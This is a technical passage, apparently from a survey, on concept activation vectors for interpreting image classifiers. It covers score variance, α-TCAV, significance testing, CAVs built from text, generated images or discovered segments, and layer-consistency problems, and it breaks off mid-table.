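Earlier work tried to stabilise the vector by changing how the classifier is trained. In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni, Shah and colleagues altered the concept examples with small adversarial changes, which are designed to disturb the model. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, this gave more stable vectors. A second version added an orthogonalisation step to separate the concept from the comparison examples more clearly. Schmalwasser and colleagues credit *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), by Pfau, Young and colleagues, with making CAVs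 more robust to variations in the data, and cite it for the logistic-regression CAVs in their own comparison. The difference of means is now the simpler option for users who mainly want a stable vector.

### Why a stable vector can give an unstable score

For a picture with gradient $z$, the sensitivity to the concept vector $v$ has variance $z \cdot \operatorname{Cov}(v)\,z$. When the variance of the vector falls as 1/N, the variance of the sensitivity does too, but TCAV uses only the sensitivity's sign.

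Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity of a single picture as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/N$. Here $N$ is the number of images used for the vector. The probability that the estimate is positive is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The picture contributes 1 to the count with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has variance $p(1-p)$.

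For a neutral concept, $\mu$ is zero and $p$ is 1/2 for every $N$. The variance is therefore 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. More images bring the estimated sensitivity closer to zero, but it is still equally likely to fall on either side.

If $\mu$ isn't zero, the sign eventually settles, but this can take many images. When $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$, the sign is correct 66% of the time with 100 images and 95% of the time with about 1,700.

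A TCAV score averages over many pictures, but they all use the same CAV, so an error in the vector can change many signs at once. If the signs were independent, the variance of the score for 100 neutral pictures would be only 0.0025. When the estimated sensitivities of two neutral pictures have correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their contributions is $\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance of the score stays above 0.083 however many pictures there are, so the standard deviation is at least about 0.29. If all the pictures have the same gradient, the correlation is 1 and the variance is 1/4, the same as for a single picture.

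Wenkmann and Garreau observed this problem in practice. As they added random examples, the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. Their intuition is that "borderline" inputs, whose sensitivities are close to zero, cause the levelling off. Such an input can only have a permanent effect if its sensitivity is exactly zero in the limit, because otherwise the sign would settle with enough examples.

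Their curves also suggest another cause. In the first hidden layer of the income network, the fitted floor for SVM scores corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 for "female" and 0.31 for "male". With the difference of means, the floor in the same layer was only 0.02. Borderline inputs should affect both methods, so much of the SVM's floor probably comes from vectors that haven't converged.

The floors also differ greatly between tasks. For logistic CAVs of stripes, zigzags and dots in layer 2 of ResNet-50, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. For adjectives in one layer of BERT, it levels off at 0.15.

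### Averaging over several runs

The usual remedy is to compute several vectors from separate batches of images and average their TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV. If the scores from $B$ runs are independent and have the same variance, their average has $1/B$ of that variance. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the trend by dividing 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs.

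Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using as many random examples as possible in a single run to get a stable vector, but averaging over several runs to get a stable score. They recommend the difference of means for the vector because it was the most stable method for any given computing time.

But dividing a fixed number of images among more runs leaves fewer images for each vector. The signs become noisier, so the expected score moves towards 0.5. With $B$ batches, the probability of a positive sign falls from $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$ to $\Phi(\sqrt{N/B}\,\mu/\sigma)$ when $\mu$ is positive. Schnoor and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias, since averaging makes the score more repeatable but can make a real effect look weaker.

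### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which replaces the sign of the sensitivity $S$ with the smooth function $\Phi(\alpha S)$. A large positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a large negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about 1/2. The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the function is and is unrelated to the error rate of the t-test. The result approaches ordinary TCAV as $\alpha$ grows, while every picture's contribution approaches 1/2 as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

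They recommend two values of $\alpha$ for different purposes. The calibrated value is

$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma},$$

which divides the sensitivity by its own standard error. The result is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate, if every true value was equally plausible beforehand. An estimate one standard error above zero counts as 0.84, and an estimate a tenth of a standard error above zero counts as 0.54. Ordinary TCAV counts both as 1.

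The matched value, $\alpha^* = \alpha^\dagger/\sqrt{B-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging over $B$ batches but needs only one vector. The score's variance is never larger than with averaging, and for a neutral concept it is about a third smaller.

Consider one picture whose true sensitivity is 0.4 times the standard error of its estimate, so that $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 0.4$. With five batches, the expected scores and variances are:

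| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TCAV | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Averaged TCAV, five batches | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five batches | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 0.61 | 0.08 |

For the averaged score, each batch has a signal-to-noise ratio of $0.4/\sqrt{5} = 0.18$, so its sign is positive with probability 0.57. The variance of the averaged score is therefore $0.57 \times 0.43 / 5 = 0.049$. The calibrated score has a mean of $\Phi(0.4/\sqrt{2}) = 0.61$.

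The true sensitivity is positive here, so a perfect method would always return 1. The average squared error is 0.34 for plain TCAV, 0.23 for averaged TCAV, 0.22 for the matched version and 0.23 for the calibrated one. Always answering 0.5, regardless of the data, would give an error of 0.25. With a signal this weak, plain TCAV does worse than that constant answer, and the other three methods do only slightly better.

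With the recommended values of $\alpha$, smoothing doesn't make the variance go to zero for a neutral concept either. Both values make the function steeper as $N$ grows, which exactly offsets the shrinking noise. For a neutral picture, the calibrated score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is always 1/12. This is a consequence of calibration, and p-values are also uniformly distributed when there is no effect. With a fixed $\alpha$, the variance would go to zero, but the score would depend on the units of the layer and no longer be a probability.

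### Standardising each picture separately

The uncertainty of a sensitivity depends on the picture, because each picture has its own gradient. The spread of sensitivities across zebra pictures doesn't measure this uncertainty, since zebra pictures may genuinely differ in how much stripes matter. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each picture's sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard error:

$$t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad \tau_i^2 = z_i \cdot \operatorname{Cov}(v)\, z_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(\kappa t_i).$$

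Here $m$ is the number of pictures in the class. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the calibrated score, and setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{B-1}$ gives the matched score. Doubling the length of the CAV doubles both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$, so $t_i$ doesn't change.

For a mean-difference CAV, we can compute $S_i$ and $\tau_i^2$ from the dot products of $z_i$ with each concept activation and each random activation, without storing a covariance matrix with billions of entries. $S_i$ is the difference between the average dot products of the two groups, and $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of the concept dot products divided by $n_c$ plus the variance of the random dot products divided by $n_r$. This makes $t_i$ the statistic of Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups have different means.

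Suppose that for one zebra picture, these dot products average 2.0 over 60 striped images and 1.5 over 60 random ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The sensitivity is 0.5 and its standard error is $\sqrt{9/60 + 16/60} = 0.65$, so $t_i$ is 0.77. Ordinary TCAV counts this picture as 1, the calibrated score counts it as 0.78, and the version matched to five batches counts it as 0.65.

If a picture's gradient is zero, Schnoor and colleagues assign it a score of 0.5. A network that does not use a concept at all then gets 0.5 instead of 0.

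They also prove that, for a whole class, the matched score equals the expected value of averaged TCAV given the vector computed from all the images. It therefore has the same mean as averaged TCAV and no more variance. The proof accounts for all pictures in a class sharing a CAV. It assumes that the vectors are normally distributed with a known covariance, which in practice the user has to estimate.

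This theorem compares α-TCAV with a form of averaging that divides both the concept images and the random images among the batches. TCAV users normally reuse the full concept set in every run, so their averages lose less signal than the theorem implies, but they also don't average out the error from the concept images. The theorem is a good reason to use all the images in one vector, but it doesn't show how much better this is than the averaging people actually do.

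### A test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested these methods on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labeled with species and visible attributes. They trained a new nonlinear classifier on the activations of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They used ten attributes and ten species, and computed each vector from 40, 160 or 400 images. They redrew the images 250 times in each setting and repeated everything with three versions of the classifier. All vectors were differences of means, and averaged TCAV used five equal batches.

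Plain TCAV had the most variable class scores. The matched version of α-TCAV had the least variable scores, and its mean stayed close to that of averaged TCAV. The variance of the vectors fell approximately as 1/N. The variance of the class scores also fell for every method, though generally more slowly, so whole classes in this data did not typically behave like a neutral concept, whose score stays random however large N gets.

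α-TCAV hardly changed the order of the concepts. Rankings correlated almost perfectly between the matched version and averaged TCAV, and between the calibrated version and plain TCAV. α-TCAV therefore adds little for someone who only wants to know which of several well-separated concepts matters most. It is more useful for deciding how much to trust a single score near 0.5.

The accuracy measure compared each picture's score with the sign of its sensitivity along a reference vector computed from many more images. The calibrated version did particularly well when the reference pooled all species, and the matched version was more robust when the reference gave each species equal weight. The measure included only pictures whose reference sensitivity was at least 2.576 standard errors from zero, so it left out the borderline pictures that smoothing should help most. Because the reference is also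 a CAV, agreement with it shows that a score is statistically reliable, but not that the vector represents the attribute it is named after.

### What does the t-test rule out?

Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the average score over many runs differs from 0.5. The test estimates error only from the differences between runs. But every run uses the same concept images, so the error in the concept mean is the same in all of them and the test can't detect it.

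A sham concept is a set of 60 random pictures labelled "concept". In each run, its vector is the difference between the mean activation of this set and the mean activation of that run's 60 random pictures. In a layer where every zebra picture has the same gradient, such as the last hidden layer of many classifiers, the run scores 1 if the sham set's mean lies further along that gradient than the mean of the run's random pictures, and 0 otherwise.

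If the sham mean lies further along than 80% of such random means, about 80% of the runs score 1. The sham mean is also the mean of 60 random pictures, so this percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The t-test checks whether the percentage differs from 50, and it usually does.

With ten runs and a threshold of 0.025, the sham concept passes if 0, 1, 9 or 10 of the runs score 1. (When all ten agree, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined, but a user would still treat the result as significant.) The number of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so the sham concept passes 4 times out of 11, or 36% of the time. With 500 runs, it fails only if between 225 and 275 of them score 1, so it passes about 90% of the time.

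The analyst chooses the number of runs, and in this example a meaningless concept is much more likely to pass the test when there are more of them. More runs give a more precise average for these particular concept images, but no further evidence that other images of the concept would give a similar result. Layers with varying gradients have the same problem, because the error shared by all runs is about as large as the differences between runs, and only those differences shrink when the test divides by $\sqrt{n}$.

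Li recommends comparing the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The random CAVs' scores average about 0.5, and the concept's runs still use the same concept images.

A better comparison would treat each sham concept the same way as the real one. The researcher could draw 99 sham sets of the same size as the concept set, pair each with the same random sets, and compute one average score for each. If the real concept's average is further from 0.5 than all 99 sham averages, the p-value is 1/100. This would require thousands of additional vectors, but if they are differences of means, computing them takes little more work than computing 99 additional averages. For a single picture, the standard error in α-TCAV serves the same purpose, as long as its covariance includes the term for the concept images.

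The runs also use the same zebra pictures. This doesn't matter for a claim about those pictures, but a claim about zebras in general needs an additional margin of error. Even if the CAV were known exactly, a score of 0.6 on 100 zebra pictures would have a standard error of about 0.05 from the choice of pictures, and using more random sets would not reduce it.

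## Can a concept vector be made without collecting labelled examples?

Estimating the concept mean more accurately requires more concept images, which someone has to find and label. A search engine can supply pictures of stripes, but labelling images for fluid around the lungs takes a radiologist. A user who thinks of a new concept halfway through a study has to start collecting examples again.

Users can avoid collecting labelled examples by computing the vector from a phrase, having an image generator make the examples, or cutting candidate concepts out of pictures they already have. Each method replaces labelling errors with errors of another kind.

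### From a phrase

CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both output vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a zebra should land near the words "a photo of a zebra". Most image classifiers have no text encoder. In 2023, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, showed how to use CLIP's encoder with them:

1. Run ImageNet training pictures through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder, which gives two vectors per picture.
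2. Fit a linear map that predicts the CLIP vector from the classifier's activation.
3. Insert the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of …", encode each one with CLIP's text encoder, and average the results.
4. Measure how strongly a picture shows the concept by the cosine similarity between its mapped activation and the phrase's vector.

The map needs fitting only once, and after that each new phrase requires a few passes through the text encoder. American lobster ranked highly among the ImageNet classes for "red food", and the pictures in that class least similar to the phrase showed uncooked lobsters.

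Moayeri and colleagues also used class names as phrases and assigned each picture to the class whose name was most similar to it. On a task with 17 broad categories of ImageNet pictures, Vision Transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. In another test, the researchers computed each picture's similarity to 28 attributes and trained a linear classifier on those 28 scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attribute labels. But a picture with an attribute scored higher on that attribute than a picture without it only about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier can evidently work well with scores that are often wrong, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of any single vector.

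In this method, the phrase's vector lies in CLIP's space, not the classifier's. But the map also defines a direction in the classifier's own layer. If the map sends an activation $a$ to $Ma + c$ and the phrase's vector is $t$, then

$$t \cdot (Ma + c) = (M^\top t)\cdot a + t \cdot c .$$

Reading the concept in CLIP's space is the same as reading it along $M^\top t$ in the classifier's layer, apart from a constant and the scaling in the cosine. This direction is a filter because $M$ predicts CLIP's vector from the activation. A map fitted the other way predicts the activation from CLIP's vector, much as PatternCAV predicts it from a label. In the earlier example, a distractor affects both numbers in the activation. If CLIP's output is a single number that records only the concept, the first map gives a direction proportional to (1.1, −1), and the reverse map gives (1, 0).

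Moayeri and colleagues tried the reverse map and found it less effective. We would expect this result from tests of how well a vector detects a concept, and it isn't evidence against using the reverse map to measure sensitivities.

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses the reverse map, from CLIP to the classifier, to turn a phrase into a CAV. It trains this linear map and another in the opposite direction on pairs of vectors that the two models produce from the same image. A phrase has no matching vector in the classifier, so training also requires that a vector mapped to the other space and back return close to where it started. This requirement applies to both text and image vectors. The method then computes sensitivities from the CAV as in TCAV.

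The test uses the last hidden layer, where the gradient is the same for every picture. Once the maps are fitted, it therefore needs no pictures, only the classifier's weights and a list of phrases to rank by sensitivity.

On an ImageNet classifier, the top phrases for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "snapping turtle", and those for "bucket" included "laundry basket" and "watering can". Most of these phrases name similar objects rather than features that the network might use. Nicolson and colleagues take these lists as a sign that the explanations are reliable, but any map that puts similar classes near one another would produce such lists.

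Their test on chest X-rays is much better because they knew what the network should have learned. They trained a network on the MIMIC-CXR collection to detect several conditions, including atelectasis, a collapsed lung. They then trained a second network after removing every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. This made a device a useful clue to atelectasis for the second network. The phrases were 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports.

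In the biased network, 44 of the 50 sentences with the highest sensitivity for atelectasis mentioned support devices, and only 2 related to atelectasis itself. In the ordinary network, the counts were 13 and 28. Consistent with this, the biased network detected atelectasis better on test images with the same bias, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.81, than on ordinary test images, where it was 0.68 (guessing gives 0.5).

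The 13 sentences in the ordinary network are harder to interpret. The network may really use devices as a clue, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy, and Nicolson and colleagues can't tell which. Without a second network for comparison, a user who saw 13 sentences about tubes wouldn't know whether to worry. Comparison also helped in a contest to find trojans, which are faults that the organisers had implanted in image classifiers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the TextCAVs entry ranked phrases by the difference in sensitivity between the trojaned network and the original one. It came third and identified all four secret trojans.

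### Copying CLIP's scores

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 unlabelled "probe" images instead of a map between the spaces. Half are the images with the highest CLIP similarity to the phrase, and half are those with the lowest. The method trains a vector in the classifier's layer so that its cosine similarity with each image's activation matches CLIP's cosine similarity between that image and the phrase. These graded similarities provide more information than yes-or-no labels would.

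The two models' similarities fall in different ranges, so copying CLIP's values directly works badly. Huang and colleagues shift and rescale CLIP's similarities to match the classifier's typical mean and standard deviation. Suppose CLIP's similarities average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the classifier's average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image with a CLIP similarity of 0.26 is two standard deviations above average, so its target becomes 0.70.

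They tested the method on 468 concepts from Broden. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Accuracy on unseen images | Cosine with the gradient of related classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 71.3% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial TCAV | 73.2% | 0.11 |
| Text2Concept | 72.4% | 0.09 |
| LG-CAV without rescaling | 67.5% | 0.06 |
| LG-CAV, full version | 76.5% | 0.26 |

(The cosines assume that the published scores, such as 26.05, are percentages.)

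In this experiment, Huang and colleagues used ten labelled images of each concept and ten of other concepts, and trained the vector to separate them as well as to match CLIP. The full version also gives more weight to probe images whose similarity to the ten concept images is steady. Because it used labelled images, the experiment doesn't test their claim that the method can train any CAV without labelled data. The results show that CLIP helps when labelled images are scarce, but not whether it can replace the 60 images per concept that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend.

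The second column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model chose the related concepts and classes by comparing their names. A vector therefore does well if it matches these pairings, even if the classifier doesn't connect the concept with the class.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers using vectors trained from text alone. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 76.3% for knowledge distillation, a standard fine-tuning method. A gain this small is weak evidence about whether the vectors match their descriptions.

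With Text2Concept and TextCAVs, the vector's accuracy depends on how well the map fits rather than on how well examples are labelled. With LG-CAV, CLIP's scores act as the labels, so an image that CLIP misjudges is in effect a mislabelled example. In all three methods, the vector also reflects whatever CLIP associates with the phrase. A map returns a vector for every phrase, even for a concept that the layer doesn't encode. With an ordinary classifier CAV, low accuracy on unseen images would reveal the problem. A user who works from text can restore that check with a few dozen labelled images, still far less work than collecting a training set for every concept.

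### From generated pictures

A text-to-image model can produce hundreds of concept images from one prompt, and the rest of the CAV procedure stays the same. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) generated images this way, discarded faulty ones using a model that handles both images and text, and computed CAVs in common ImageNet classifiers. They compared each CAV with one made from real photographs and conclude that generated images can give faithful CAVs, particularly for simple concepts such as textures. They also conclude that fine-tuning the generator on a few real images is promising.

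The supplement to *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* lists the cosine similarity for each of 34 concepts. These are some of the highest and lowest for Stable Diffusion 1.5, next to a version labelled "+ DB", which is apparently the fine-tuned one:

| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 + DB |
|---|---|---|
| cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| kitchen | 0.89 | 0.91 |
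| honeycombed | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| cracked | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| striped | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| sphere | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| fin | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| pen | 0.32 | 0.93 |

Simplicity doesn't explain this pattern well. The 14 textures from "bubbly" to "wrinkled" average 0.74 without fine-tuning, but a group of ten mostly complex concepts, such as "cloister", "guitarist" and "rodent", averages 0.78. Stripes, the standard example of a simple concept, are among the worst. The remaining ten concepts, including "pen", "fin" and "cast iron", average 0.54 without fine-tuning and 0.72 with it.

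Even two sets of real photographs don't give identical vectors, so a similarity below 1 isn't necessarily caused by the generator. For "taxi sign", however, the similarity among vectors from real images was 0.93, while vectors from generated images reached only 0.46 to 0.67, depending on the generator.

Newer generators haven't solved the problem. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 concepts with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, using fixed prompts and no fine-tuning. Each generator made 200 images per concept. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity to vectors from real images of 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The similarity for a single concept could also vary between generators. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion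 but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

Astolfi and colleagues also computed vectors from separate subsets of the same concept's images. Vectors from generated images were more alike than vectors from real ones at every sample size, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the generated images. A stable CAV can therefore still misrepresent the concept. Images that share one style vary little, so their mean settles quickly, but it settles on the generator's version of the concept, and generating more images doesn't bring it closer to the mean of real images.

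The difference can change a study's conclusion. Using mean-difference CAVs, Astolfi and colleagues computed TCAV scores for concepts and related classes, averaged over four networks:

| Concept and class | Real photographs | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotted, Dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| steeple, church | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

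To check the vectors, they then used an image model to remove the concept from each class picture, for example the grass around a golf ball, and measured how much the concept's importance fell. Unlike the TCAV score, this measure of importance takes the size of the effect into account. Importance fell by 0.031 on average with real vectors, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. With real vectors, it also fell more where the edit lowered the class's probability more, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The edits may change more than the concept, but these results are still some evidence that the real vectors are better.

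Using generated images therefore replaces labelling errors with the generator's biases. A prompt for a realistic close-up in natural light produces mostly close-ups of that kind, and a network may represent them differently from the cluttered photographs it will be used on. Fine-tuning on real images helps, but someone has to collect a few.

### From the class's own pictures

Phrases and generators both require the user to think of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wanted to find concepts that nobody had thought of testing. Their method, ACE, needs only a trained classifier and pictures of one class:

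1. Cut each picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, once into about 15 pieces, once into 50 and once into 80. Large pieces can show whole objects, and small ones textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a normal input, run it through the network and record its activation.
3. Group the activations with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
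4. Discard the segments that lie far from their group's centre.
5. Treat each remaining group as a concept set, compute its CAV and rank the groups by TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 pictures per class, or about 7,250 segments, and applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception v3.

The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. A user who listed concepts in advance might never have included jerseys.

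To test whether the groups were coherent, 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. In a second experiment, people saw four segments from one group next to four random segments, chose the more meaningful set and described it in one word. They chose the ACE group 95.6% of the time, but on average only 56% of people used the most common word or a synonym for it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

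The new error comes from naming the group. A coherent group of segments may have no obvious name, and a TCAV score for "face" means something different from one for "person". *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) proposes suggesting words automatically, using a shared text-image space like CLIP's. The method gave meaningful descriptions for vectors whose concepts were already known, but whether people find the descriptions helpful has not been tested. It also reintroduces the errors of the text-based methods.

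ACE's segments have irregular outlines, so it must fill the rest of each frame, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the choice of filler can bias the concepts ACE finds. ACE also can't find a concept that doesn't fit inside a segment, such as the arrangement of an object's parts.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the rankings by editing pictures. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. The collages are good evidence that the segments are enough for the network to identify those classes. The removals are harder to interpret, because they leave grey patches that make a picture unlike anything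 in the training data, and this alone may cause errors.

### Splitting an activation into parts

K-means puts each segment in exactly one group, but a piece of a picture can show a wheel and the road at the same time. Factorisation methods allow for this. They stack the activations of many image patches as the rows of a matrix $A$ and look for two smaller matrices with

$$A \approx UV .$$

The rows of $V$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each vector in a patch. In non-negative matrix factorisation, neither matrix has negative entries, so a patch is a sum of parts that never cancel.

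Kumar and Ahuja review several methods of this kind in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. ICE replaces ACE's clustering with non-negative factorisation, and its developers found the resulting concepts easier to interpret. CRAFT applies the same factorisation repeatedly to split concepts into sub-concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that CRAFT found eyes, noses and fluffy ears for the dog breed class "English springer". CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, which allows negative entries. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models, learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them.

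### Do the discovered concepts account for the output?

A method that returns five vectors and their importances for a class appears to explain the class's score. Kumar and Ahuja's paper, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests this by trying to reconstruct the scores from the explanation. For each picture, they multiply the amount of each concept by its importance and add up the results:

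$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_k .$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the reconstructed logit for class $i$, $p_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance for the class. They compare the reconstruction with the network's real output for all classes, not just the predicted one. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and reconstructed class probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst. If the real probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reconstructed ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

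They first checked the measure on explanations of known quality. In the last layer, each class's logit is the activation's dot product with a weight vector, plus a constant. A perfect explanation therefore uses that vector's direction as the concept and its length as the importance. The error was 0 for this explanation, 0.86 when they randomized the importances and 0.88 when they randomized the vectors too. An earlier measure, from the work on ICE, still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it doesn't use them.

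They then had each method find five concepts per class in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| Random vectors and importances | 0.88 | 1.3% |

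(MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions instead of one, and ConceptSHAP looks for vectors from which the network's predictions can be recovered.)

CRAFT's probabilities were as far from the network's as those of a random explanation, although its top class was usually right. Finding more than five concepts per class barely helped CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP or CDISCO, and sometimes made them worse. Kumar and Ahuja suggest this is partly because most of these methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class. The vectors for "piano" then have to produce a suitably low score on pictures of crabs, which were not used to find them.

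The test is strict, because someone who uses CRAFT to find which concepts matter for a class may want only a ranking, not importances that can be added up. A large error means that these concepts and importances, combined in the simplest way, don't reproduce the network's output, but the network may still use the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja also tested only the last layer and didn't score ACE, which normally works in an earlier one. Even so, for most of the methods they tested, a list of five discovered concepts was far from a complete explanation, though it looks like one. ACE's finding about jerseys doesn't depend on completeness, because it concerns a single concept, and a user can test it by editing pictures or collecting labelled examples of jerseys.

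## Does the vector stand for the concept it is named after?

The person who chooses the images also names the CAV. If someone collects 60 pictures of red things and calls the resulting vector "red", the vector may also stand for triangles, or only for red things on the left of the picture, and the calculation would not show this. Even a stable vector that separates unseen images well can have the wrong name.

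Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial pictures, to study this problem. Each picture contains four objects, each with a colour, shape, texture, size and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one picture can belong to many classes. A small convolutional network learned the classes with 99.98% accuracy. It could hardly have reached that accuracy without using colour, shape and texture correctly, so the researchers had a good idea in advance of which concepts should matter for which class.

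### Scores that change with the layer

In this network, TCAV gave "cross" a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Classifier accuracy for shapes was above 93% in every layer used, so poor classifiers don't explain the contradiction. Nicolson and colleagues found something similar with ResNet-50 and real photographs. Stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones, although accuracy for stripes was above 96% throughout.

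They call two CAVs in different layers consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the rest of the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for the earlier layer's activation $a$ on every input.

Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, a)$, and these units break the condition. If adding $v_1$ raises $a$ by 1, the output rises by 1 when $a$ starts at 2, by 0.5 when it starts at −0.5, and by 0 when it starts at −3, so no single $v_2$ matches all three. More generally, Nicolson and colleagues prove that for a smooth $f$ the condition holds only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$. A network is unlikely to learn a function that repeats in exactly the direction of a CAV.

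The definition is so demanding that almost any pair of vectors in a nonlinear network would fail it, including vectors that represent a concept perfectly. The size of the mismatch is therefore more informative than its existence. For stripes in a late layer of ResNet-50, the mismatch between ordinary CAVs was smaller than with random vectors, but larger than with a $v_2$ optimised to match $v_1$, which still didn't match exactly.

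The chain rule shows why the scores can disagree. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the class's logit as a function of the earlier and the later activation, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at a particular picture. Then

$$\nabla h_1(a) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot J v_1 .$$

The sensitivity to $v_1$ in the earlier layer therefore equals the sensitivity to $Jv_1$ in the later layer. If the later CAV points in a different direction from $Jv_1$, the sensitivities to the two CAVs can have opposite signs. Because $J$ changes from picture to picture, a single later CAV usually can't match the earlier one for the whole class.

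To measure how often this matters, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $p$ of layers whose score is above the average score of random CAVs, and computed $|2p - 1|$. This is 1 if the scores at all layers fall on the same side of that average, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes on ResNet-50. (If a coin flip decided the side for each of four layers, the average would be 0.375.) Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but the value was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases. A study that uses one layer therefore has a real chance of reporting a sign that differs at other layers.

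He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by merging the CAVs from all layers into a single global vector. They train their system in three stages:

1. For each layer, an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, shortens the CAVs to a common length. For GoogLeNet this is 4,096 numbers.
2. A second network moves the shortened vectors for the same concept closer together across layers, and away from vectors made from two random sets.
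3. A third network combines the layers' vectors into one. The autoencoders then turn this vector back into one CAV per layer, and TCAV uses those CAVs as usual.

These are the average scores for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation across layers in brackets:

| Network | Concept | Ordinary TCAV | With the global vector |
|---|---|---|---|
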